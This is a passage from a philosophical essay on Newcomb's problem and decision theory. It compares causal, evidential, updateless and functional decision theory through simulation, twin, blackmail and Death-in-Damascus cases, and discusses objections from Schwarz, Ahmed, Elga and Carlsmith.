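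His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. He estimates from a sample how most people in the population choose. If most take one box, he puts $1,000,000 in every participant's opaque box. If most take both, he leaves them all empty. Suppose the participants know that 80% of the population choose alike, but not which choice they make. A participant who considers herself typical, and who at first thinks either majority equally likely, can reason:

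P(most take one | I take one) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is then $800,000, and that of taking both is $201,000. But her choice does not affect what the majority chooses, and whatever the majority chooses, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

In Neal's view, the agent's choice and the contents of the box are linked only by common causes she doesn't know about, such as the local climate, shared genes, or a book that many of her neighbours have read. If she knew all of these causes, she would take both boxes, whatever the causes turned out to be. So she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them. He suspects that people find this harder to see than in the smoking case because a lesion is either there or not, while the possible influences on a person's reasoning are endless.

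The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects that last step. Neal quotes his reply to John Pollock, who imagined a predictor relying on a gene for which the chooser could take a test. Pollock argued that she should take both boxes after either result, and so should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes her problem, because taking one box is a sign that the million is there only before she knows the result. Assuming that this difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong. He could likewise say of the impersonal problem that someone who knows how the majority chooses should take both boxes, while someone who doesn't know has a reason to take one.

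Neal challenges this position by asking whether someone should pay to learn if she has the lesion. He thinks that under EDT she should pay and then smoke whatever the result, which seems to him clearly irrational. But applying EDT's formula appears to give a different answer. In the earlier smoking example, a follower of EDT who abstained without a test scored −2. Suppose taking the test is no evidence about her health, so her chance of cancer stays at 0.5. She would smoke after either result, for an expected score of 1 − 5 = −4. She should therefore refuse even a free test.

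Refusing free information is almost as embarrassing. In *Newcomb University*, a short philosophical play by Elga (2020), Professor Evidentia does this. Last week, a machine that predicts her well gave her visitor twenty shocks if it expected Evidentia not to shock the visitor today. Evidentia therefore prepares to give the visitor one shock, as a sign that the twenty never happened. When the visitor offers to say what did happen, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would make the shock pointless. Ahmed could accept this behaviour as a drawback of caring about what one's acts indicate, but most causalists would take it as a reason not to care about that.

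Neal also gives an example about voting, which Ahmed compares to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. A selfish voter who follows EDT may vote because her doing so suggests that like-minded people will too. Neal imagines a conscientious liberal in a country where conscientious people are mostly conservative. If she thinks conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way, her voting suggests that the other side will vote too, so under EDT she should stay at home. She should probably stay at home under CDT as well, but only because one vote is so unlikely to matter.

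Ahmed can defend his view as consistent across all these cases. Neither side can appeal to doubts about who the chooser is, and this is what matters for the simulation argument. If the chooser knows that the predictor works from statistics, there is no copy of her that she might be. The argument could apply to her only if she should treat the prediction itself as something she might be. Cooper and colleagues suggest this, but the suggestion needs its own defence.

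### A copy with nothing to gain

Even if the predictor uses a simulation, CDT's recommendation depends on what the simulation wants. The predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses, and it will never spend a dollar. If it cares only about itself, the contents of the real box don't matter to it. A selfish chooser can then ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, because neither choice would benefit her if she were. If her credence that she is the simulation is 1/2, one-boxing costs her $500 on average, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

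*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the simulation would work for its real counterpart, and acknowledges that the theory may fail here. The post's only defence is that a designer would want to build an agent this way, which gives a selfish agent no reason to change. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues more generally that agents in such problems decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

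Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a being to be indifferent to the real chooser when its thoughts are nearly identical to the chooser's and it can never be sure that it isn't the chooser. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because it would require a concern for "me" that does not extend to people who closely resemble me. But I change from minute to minute, he argues, so this kind of selfishness would give me no reason to care about my future self either.

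This argument assumes that people care about their future selves because of resemblance. An ordinary egoist can instead care about her future self because that person will have grown out of her, with her body and her memories of today. The simulation and the real chooser are not related in this way. Both grew out of the person whom the predictor scanned, so they are more like twins. A woman of thirty may resemble her identical twin more closely than she will resemble herself at eighty. It may be unattractive for her to save for her own old age and leave her twin to do the same, but it is coherent.

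Being unsure whether she is real doesn't give a selfish chooser a reason to care about the real chooser either. A selfish person may be unsure whether she holds a winning lottery ticket, but this gives her no reason to care who gets the prize if she doesn't. In the same way, a selfish chooser can want the money if she is real without caring whether the real chooser gets it if she is not.

Another difficulty for Neal's position is that he treats the simulation and the flesh-and-blood chooser as two people, but also requires that choosers in a Newcomb problem have no wish to affect what another participant receives. Read strictly, this requirement rules out the concern for another's payoff that his calculation depends on. He could relax the rule for copies, or say that every chooser wants the person who walked into the building to leave rich, but either change would add a substantive assumption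 about the chooser's aims.

It would be a small one, however. Let c be the value that the simulation puts on a dollar for the real chooser, as a fraction of the value that the real chooser puts on it. The gain from taking one box becomes

s × c × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

where s is the chooser's credence that she is the simulation. At s = 1/2 this is positive whenever c is above 1/1000. A copy that would give up one dollar so that its original could have a thousand is about at the break-even point, and anyone more generous should take one box. So the objection succeeds against a nearly perfect egoist and fails against almost everyone else.

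### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

An egoist can still have reason to worry about being a copy if the copy has something to lose. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. An organisation that never lies sends him a message that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message, and the organisation will torture him if he does not surrender. Dr. Evil cares only about himself, but he surrenders if he thinks it likely enough that he is the duplicate. A Newcomb predictor who wanted selfish choosers to take one box could similarly reward or punish his simulations of them.

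Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think the two possibilities equally likely. More generally, he argues that someone who cannot tell which of several situations in the same world they are in should give each equal credence. He supports this with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga says that whoever wakes should still think heads 10% likely, since he learns nothing about the toss by waking.

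Now suppose instead that both men wake, and let a be the credence each should have that he is Al. If one of them learns that either "heads and I am Al" or "tails and I am the duplicate" is true, he has the same evidence about the coin as the man who woke alone. His credence in heads should therefore be 10% again:

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

The only solution is a = 1/2. By the same reasoning, a chooser with one perfect simulation would assign a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation.

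Brian Weatherson replied in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* that Elga had confused risk with uncertainty. A bet on a fair coin involves risk, because the bettor knows the odds. Someone who has no idea which of two duplicates he is may have no odds to go on, and in that case he need not assign a probability of 1/2 to being either one. Weatherson also argued that principles like Elga's lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases, and he questioned the idea of evidence that Elga relied on.

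If the two-boxer merely declines to name an exact credence that she is simulated, and would accept anything from 10% to 90%, CDT still favours one box at every value in that range. Her range would have to reach below 1/1001 to change this, and CDT clearly favours both boxes only if the whole range lies below that value. The doubt about evidence could help her more. If seeing a real box gives her evidence that nobody could get from a simulated one, the real chooser may be entitled to feel sure that she is real, even though a simulation would feel just as sure. CDT then recommends that she take both boxes, and she gets $1,000 if the simulation is accurate.

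### Twins in different shoes

Some people whose choices are linked have no doubt about who they are. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which the twins wear differently coloured shoes. Suppose both know that the twin in the left cell wears red and the twin in the right cell wears blue, so each can tell which twin she is by looking down. Shoe colour plays no part in how they reason about money, so their choices are as closely linked as if the shoes matched.

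Suppose both twins care only about how much money the left-hand prisoner gets. If neither can tell which prisoner she is, each has a causal reason to cooperate, since hers may be the choice that brings the left-hand prisoner the million. If the left-hand twin is given red shoes, she loses that reason, because she knows that leaving her thousand will only cost her $1,000. If each twin instead wants money for herself, under CDT both should take the thousand, with or without the shoes.

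Cooper and colleagues conclude that CDT can miss the ex ante optimal policy whenever the people an agent thinks she might be differ from the people whose behaviour varies with hers. They therefore consider letting an agent give some credence to being in a position where she would see something different. A two-boxer will find this far-fetched, since a woman looking at her red shoes seems to have excellent evidence that she is not the twin in blue. The two-boxer will add that the link between the twins never depended on their ignorance, so ignorance cannot be what makes cooperation look rational. Anyone who still wants the twins to cooperate has to find the reason in the link itself.

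### Why they aren't rich

Two-boxers still have to explain why they so often get only $1,000. Elga's play makes their position look as silly as possible. Professor Causey, an expert on causal decision theory, works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If the scan predicts that he will touch the outlet, he gets a shock if he does and a slightly worse one if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, he gets no shock either way, but hears a pleasant tune if he touches it. He is better off touching it in either case, so he touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while children, cats and first-year students walk by unharmed.

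Elga lists several defenses of Causey that causalists can offer. First, every outcome open to someone like Causey involved a shock, so choosing the milder one is no disgrace. Lewis gave the same answer about the million in Newcomb's problem, and Ahmed disputes it by proposing a different account of which outcomes are open to someone. Causalists can also say, as they do of one-boxing, that Causey should cultivate a disposition to leave outlets alone, or find a job elsewhere, without conceding that touching them is irrational. Finally, readers may be picturing an ordinary outlet, which nobody has a reason to touch. Opponents answer that we avoid ordinary outlets because people who touch them get shocks, and the same is true of the outlets in Causey's case.

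Elga thinks Causey's case and Evidentia's have the same structure, so anyone who finds both professors irrational has to give up one of those reactions. He thinks a full defence of either theory should also explain why the mistaken reaction is so tempting. Two-boxers can partly explain this if people fail to take the strange set-up at face value.

Neal offers the two-boxer a clearer answer in the impersonal problem. No one-boxer there is richer than a two-boxer in the same population, so nobody can taunt a two-boxer by pointing to one. The taunt is possible again if we pool two populations of equal size, one with 80% one-boxers and the other with 80% two-boxers. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal replies to a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma that nobody controls which group she belongs to. That reply is easier to accept in the impersonal problem, since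 one-boxers average more there entirely because most of them live in the richer population.

Two-boxers often go on to say that every one-boxer could have done better by $1,000. Ahmed has a counterexample, which he calls Newcomb insurance. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

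| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80% of the time, betting that he was right has an expected gain of $5, so once she has chosen, a follower of CDT will bet that way. But whether she took one box or two, she would have been $50 better off making the other choice and the opposite bet, whatever the predictor expected. So a one-boxer can tell her that she too could have done better.

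Neal answers that only a predictor who simulates people could run this game. A follower of CDT who compares whole plans will keep changing her mind, because each of her two plans looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. Her final choice is then effectively random, so a predictor could not foresee it by sorting people into categories. If the predictor simulates her, she may be the simulation, and the plan of taking one box and betting that the predictor was right becomes ratifiable, with an expected value of nearly $125. This answer is only partly convincing, because Ahmed's objection was aimed at a follower of CDT who thinks one step at a time, knowing how she will bet later, and she does settle on a choice.

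The two-boxers' reply to the objection that one-boxers end up richer is most convincing when the predictor uses statistics. A two-boxer with an empty box can then say that the predictor left it empty because of other people's choices, which she did not control. If the predictor simulated her, the box is empty because a copy of her, reasoning as she did, took both. She can still truthfully say that nothing she did made it empty, but the copy could not truthfully have said the same.

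## The agent as an algorithm with many instances

Someone who regards herself as an algorithm thinks that she and her copy made a single decision, so she will not accept the two-boxer's excuse that the copy's choice left the box empty. She only has to ask what the algorithm should return, given that it returns the same thing wherever it runs.

### Seeing the million and leaving the thousand

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count *Good and Real* (2006), by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, among the forerunners of their theory. They credit it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if he expects that the chooser would leave the $1,000 if she saw both boxes full. Once she sees the million, followers of EDT agree with followers of CDT that she should take both boxes, because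 her choice can no longer be evidence about what the large box contains. A reliable predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory rarely see the million.

Leaving the $1,000 in plain view strikes many people as absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this choice with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the passenger has nothing to gain by paying, so a follower of CDT or EDT would not pay. Such a passenger therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure.

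In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, whose followers pay the driver and leave the $1,000. They do not use an observation to rule out possibilities. They ask which response to it would have the best expected results, judged by the beliefs they held beforehand. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the chooser would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Her possible responses to seeing the million are worth:

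Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000. The ex ante optimal policy thus becomes the standard for every choice, even when the agent has learned that she could gain by departing from it.

### Two calculators

This calculation assumes that the prediction varies with the chooser's policy. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, defended such assumptions with an example. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, but have not worked out the product. Someone trustworthy tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

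You might give each calculator a 50% chance of showing 669,186 and a 50% chance of showing 669,168. If the two displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing the first number in Mongolia and the second on Neptune. But you would not pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens. In an ordinary causal diagram, knowing the complete state of both machines would make any remaining uncertainty about one independent of any remaining uncertainty about the other. Here it does not, because your remaining uncertainty is about arithmetic.

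Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both displays. He uses it to represent something you do not know, not a physical cause, and including it gives you sensible odds. The node stands for an algorithm together with its inputs (a computation), because two calculators that both multiply will show different answers if given different numbers.

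He then replaces the product with a decision. Andy is a human mind running on hardware that can be copied exactly. The predictor copies him and his surroundings at 7 a.m., runs the copy, and fills the box to match its choice. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An onlooker who knows Andy's exact state at 7 a.m., but has not computed what he will do, should expect the two choices to match. Her diagram therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision procedure, with arrows to both choices.

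Bob, a follower of CDT, watches a thousand such games and learns to infer what is in each player's box from that player's choice. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as if it had no causes and concludes that his box will be empty whatever he does. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. A follower of timeless decision theory uses the same diagram when she plays as when she watches, and treats her decision as the value of the shared node.

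Bob can reply that he has not exempted himself from any prediction, since he would still bet that the contents of his own box matched his choice. He only denies that his choice can bring about the match. The calculator example shows that two events can be correlated without a signal and without any remaining uncertainty about their physical causes, but not that someone whose decision is one of those events should count the other among its results.

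### The rule and its diagram

Functional decision theory (FDT) makes that further claim explicit. The conference paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, in a paper with the same title.

A follower of FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies what a calculator shows would have written something different if the calculator had shown something different. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen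 to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The formal rule borrows an operation called "do" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To calculate with do(X = a), the agent sets X to a in her diagram, updates whatever lies downstream of X, and leaves everything else alone. CDT and FDT apply it to different nodes:

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), x]

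FDT: choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the value of the outcome and E is its expectation. P is the agent's credences, G is her diagram of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. When a follower of CDT diagrams Newcomb's problem, the prediction is not downstream of her act. A follower of FDT draws arrows from the function's output to both her act and the prediction, which determines what is in the box. The table assumes that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and q is again the credence that the million is there.

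| | What the chooser sets | What varies with it | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act | Her winnings | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | Her function's output | Her act, the prediction, the box's contents and her winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, arrows run from the function's output to both prisoners' acts, so the only outcomes to compare are a million each and a thousand each. A prisoner who follows FDT never considers the case in which she takes the thousand and her twin leaves hers, because no output of the function leads to it. The two-boxer's argument that taking the money is better whatever the other prisoner does relies on such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this reasoning to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same.

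Twins in differently coloured shoes complicate this, because x includes what each twin sees. The twin in red sets the function's output for red shoes and the twin in blue sets its output for blue shoes, so the rule links their acts only if the diagram also connects those two outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. Suppose each twin judges policies by her own expected winnings before she sees her shoes, when both colours are equally likely. Leaving the money whatever colour she wears is worth $1,000,000, while taking it in red and leaving it in blue is worth an average of $500,500, so both twins leave it.

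### One instance or all of them

According to the simulation argument, the chooser influences either the act or the prediction but doesn't know which. With one simulation, her expected gain from taking one box is $499,500. According to FDT, she influences both. If the predictor is perfect, she gains $999,000 regardless of her credence that she is the simulation.

Several problems for the simulation argument therefore don't affect FDT's recommendation. A selfish chooser who is certain that she is real still takes one box, because her function's output determines what is in her own box. The predictor's model doesn't have to be conscious either, and could be notes on scratch paper, provided that it reliably arrives at her function's output. In the case with three simulations and a vote, causal reasoning could leave every copy taking both boxes because each expected the others to. A follower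 of FDT doesn't take her copies' behaviour as given, so she has no reason to stay with that worse result.

Nate Soares goes further and doubts that the chooser has anything to be unsure about. If two exact copies have had the same experiences in indistinguishable rooms, he thinks "you" refers to both of them, and once you know all the physical facts, no further fact settles which one you are. On his view, the copies become different people only when they start to observe different things. If he is right, a credence of 1/2 that you are the simulation isn't about anything. Dr. Evil might still want to know whether he is about to be tortured, and Soares would presumably have to tell him that one of the people he is about to become will be tortured.

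### Which correlations count

FDT and EDT recommend the same choices in Newcomb's problem and in the twins' case, but FDT does not take every correlation into account. Soares and Levinstein illustrate this with a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either the house has no termites and she will send him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not send the money.

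The letter arrives. For a follower of EDT, paying is now conclusive evidence that the house is clean, so she pays. For a follower of FDT, her function's output affects when the predictor sends the letter, but not whether there are termites. If p is the probability of termites, her expected losses are:

Pay on receiving the letter: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

Refuse: p × 1,000,000

If an agent treats her choice as the output of an algorithm with many instances, the same rule recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the medical cases where smoking is harmless and a gene causes cancer. A gene may affect which function a person's brain computes, but it cannot change what a given function returns.

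Soares and Levinstein think CDT fails even in a case where the right answer should be uncontroversial. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in that city. He predicts your choices perfectly but cannot foresee the toss of a truly random coin, and someone offers to sell you such a coin for $1. You value your life at $1,000, so the even chance of survival you get by using the coin is worth $500, or $499 after paying for it.

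Causal reasoning treats Death's location as already fixed, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Your credences in the two locations add up to 1, so going to the less likely city seems to be worth at least $500. You therefore keep your dollar instead of buying the coin, and you certainly die. A follower of FDT buys the coin because she counts both staying and fleeing as worth nothing, since Death will be wherever her procedure sends her.

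Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he answers that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong. Still, the coin is harder for two-boxers to explain away than Newcomb's million. They can't say that the predictor rewards irrational people, since anyone who buys the coin gets the same even chance.

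### Omicron and the part of you that decides

Few predictors could run a copy of a whole person. Soares argues that they don't need to, because the procedure a person uses to make a simple choice is only a small part of that person. He imagines that Omega, the usual name for a perfect predictor, has a little sister called Omicron. Omicron can't work out what you would draw if someone gave you a pen, but she can easily work out whether you would take one box. She does this by reasoning through a short calculation that you also carry out when you choose, without reproducing your memories and sensations.

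Soares therefore denies that he, as a whole person, controls the past. His decision procedure controls what happens after each of its runs, and one of those runs is in Omicron's head, before she fills the box. No decision procedure can control events before its earliest instance.

The simulation argument does not help against Omicron, because a chooser who remembers her childhood has little reason to suspect that she is a few steps of someone else's reasoning. FDT still applies, since it requires only that the calculation be the same. But she then controls the prediction only in the sense that it depends on the same calculation as her choice, which may be less control than she hoped for.

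Soares gives the example of two people playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together but a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Both follow the same simple reasoning and choose the stag. He says that their shared calculation controls both of them, and that neither controls the other. If they also got a bonus for making identical drawings, they would probably fail to earn it, because a drawing depends on many more details of each person.

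Some decisions depend on more of a person than others. Aaronson's chooser let her memories settle how many boxes to take, by counting the letters in the names of confiscated candy bars, and Omicron could not have predicted her choice. Soares grants that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem brings much more of herself to it than he does, because he settled on a rule long ago. So it is easiest to believe that a predictor has run your decision procedure if you have already adopted a simple one. But a predictor could also forecast Soares's choice by reading his published opinions. Whether she would then be running his procedure depends on what counts as running an algorithm.

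### Acting for situations you are not in

Even if an agent's choice settles what every instance does, choosing on that basis may be unwise. Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

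FDT's recommendation depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin would cost $1,000,000, and that he always blackmails people who would pay but mistakenly blackmails a fraction e of those who would refuse. Payers lose $1 and refusers lose an average of e × $1,000,000, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in a million. A commenter on Schwarz's post made the general point that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

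Soares defends such refusals by dividing each problem into two cases, one in which the prediction is accurate and one in which it is not. All the theories give these cases the same weights, and all recommend paying if the blackmailer has made a mistake. They can therefore disagree only about the case in which the prediction is accurate. In that case, nobody who would refuse is blackmailed, so if you imagine receiving the demand and refusing it, you are imagining something that cannot happen.

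This explains why refusers do well on average. It does not remove Schwarz's difficulty, because someone who holds the demand and is sure that she will refuse can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She gives up everything for the sake of cases that she knows are not hers. (Critics make the same complaint about a case called Bomb, in which she gives up her life.)

Another of Schwarz's cases concerns the claim that one decision covers every instance. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. As Schwarz reads FDT, the man should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT would. A commenter objected that the father's problem must have been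 different, since the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that the problems were the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by pointing to how well its followers do. They say they know of no "fair" problem in which followers of FDT do worse than followers of a rival theory. A problem is fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the usual ones, but the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only for people he expects to take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while people who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

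Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because whether the agent gets the million depends on what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no less fair than Newcomb's problem. The two do differ, since a disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem is a disposition to do something in the problem the agent actually faces. But a two-boxer will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on something she can't control, which is what is already in the box. Only someone who already agrees that a choice can settle a prediction can use this definition of fairness to exclude Newcomb's Revenge and admit Newcomb's problem.

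### Supposing that a function returns something else

Every calculation in FDT requires the agent to consider what would happen if her function had a different output. But a function has only one output for a given input. If FDT returns "one box" for her beliefs and observations, it does so by mathematical necessity. Supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and they do not agree on how to evaluate one.

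Schwarz raises three difficulties, one of which concerns FDT's use of impossible suppositions. Mathematicians also make such suppositions, for example that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, everything follows from them. The impossible supposition that the function returns "both boxes" would then imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

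His second difficulty is that an agent who makes such a supposition may end up with credences that violate the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic principles, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires suppositions to leave an agent's credences coherent.

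The third difficulty is deciding how much else would change if FDT returned a different output in Newcomb's problem. Its outputs in other problems might change too, and an agent might then choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a satisfactory account is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a small part of such an account, enough to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if her own output changed.

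The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who does not yet know what she will do. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky allows reasoning about impossibilities only while one does not know that they are impossible. Once someone has proved Fermat's last theorem, he says, supposing it false leads to a visible contradiction, from which anything follows. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, an agent called Fiona is nearly certain that she will take one box and still has to evaluate taking both. They say that she should imagine other things being different too, much as elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Yudkowsky warned against this kind of supposition in the 2010 paper.

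They also reply that CDT has the same problem, because imagining that a deterministic agent acts differently while her decision function stays the same is imagining an impossibility too. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine this. When causal decision theorists ask what would happen if she took one box, they imagine that her decision function returns "one box". The predictor's copy may then have returned something else, but only because it was not computing the same function as she was. Such a situation is possible, even if she is sure that it is not actual. It becomes contradictory only if she also keeps the copy accurate in the imagined situation, and the two sides disagree about whether she should.

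Schwarz wonders why followers of FDT need impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem, which is possible even if false. This would work for a predictor who has examined her, since he would have found a different disposition and made a different forecast. It seems less suited to twins, because if one prisoner had been a different kind of agent, it does not follow that the other would have been too. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about an agent who asks what would happen if she used another decision function. She would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function forecasts as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the original difficulty.

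For now, FDT's formula takes the diagram G as given, which avoids the problem. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows from a function's output to the systems that depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Levinstein add that a predictor usually runs only an approximation of the agent, so FDT also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

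In Newcomb's problem and the twins' case, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the arrows themselves, and the recommendation follows from those arrows. The formula therefore calculates what an agent should do if her choice settles what her other instances do, but it cannot establish that her choice settles this. Some functional decision theorists hope to drop the intervention and have the agent condition on her function's output, as a follower of EDT conditions on her act. Yudkowsky and Soares did not adopt this version because they had no definition of the probability of an outcome given a false mathematical statement.

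## Control through correlation, without locating the algorithm

If an evidential reasoner thinks that a predictor or a distant twin will very probably match her choice, she already has the conditional probabilities she needs for her formula. She doesn't need the arrows that functional decision theorists have trouble drawing. It makes no difference to her whether the match comes from a shared algorithm, a shared gene or something nobody has thought of.

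### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for this kind of control in a 2021 essay about whether we can control the past. In his main example, a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you exactly, place the two copies too far apart to exchange signals in time, and give both the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard and markers. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

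Unless a computer malfunctions, both copies will do the same thing, so whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on the other one. You could not make the boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it. So either you both get a million or you both get a thousand. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand, and he objects that CDT compares sums that nobody should expect. Suppose you are initially 99% confident that your copy will take the thousand. CDT then values taking it at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000. But you know that if you send a million you will also receive one, so you should not expect $10,000.

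A causalist can answer that she uses these figures to compare what her two acts would bring about, not to forecast what she will get, and that only the $1,000 difference between them matters. Carlsmith's complaint will mostly persuade people who already think an act's expected value should be what one expects to get by doing it.

Carlsmith says that you control what your copy does, without causing it or changing the past. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and both copies choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and the program already determined Friday's output, and your choice settles what that output was always going to be rather than replacing one output with another. Carlsmith compares this with ordinary choices in a deterministic world, where people still decide what to do even though the future is fixed in advance. Each copy controls the other in the same sense, so neither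 is in charge. Carlsmith doesn't insist that one-boxing is the only choice that deserves to be called rational, and he is unsure what should replace CDT.

One reader objected that if the program will in fact take the thousand, it is just as impossible for both copies to send the million as for the copies to differ. Functional decision theorists face the same difficulty when they suppose that a function returns something other than what it actually returns. An evidential reasoner can mostly avoid it, because she only needs the probability that her copy sends the million given that she does, and she has that probability as long as she isn't certain what she will do. If she becomes certain that she will take the thousand, the probability is undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability.

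### Links between people who are not copies

Carlsmith would also cooperate with a twin he could tell apart from himself. The twins might wear different hats, or the authorities might have altered the copy's values so that one twin wants to build a utopia and the other to make paperclips. As with the twins in different shoes, uncertainty about location gives neither twin a reason to cooperate, but each still has an evidential reason if their choices are correlated closely enough and the benefits of cooperation are large enough.

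To show that such a correlation can feel like control, Carlsmith imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. However you try to trick the predictor, the opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both. After enough rounds, you would feel that you could decide what it contained. He admits that the example works best when the predictor has a very detailed model of you, because people choose more erratically when nothing is at stake.

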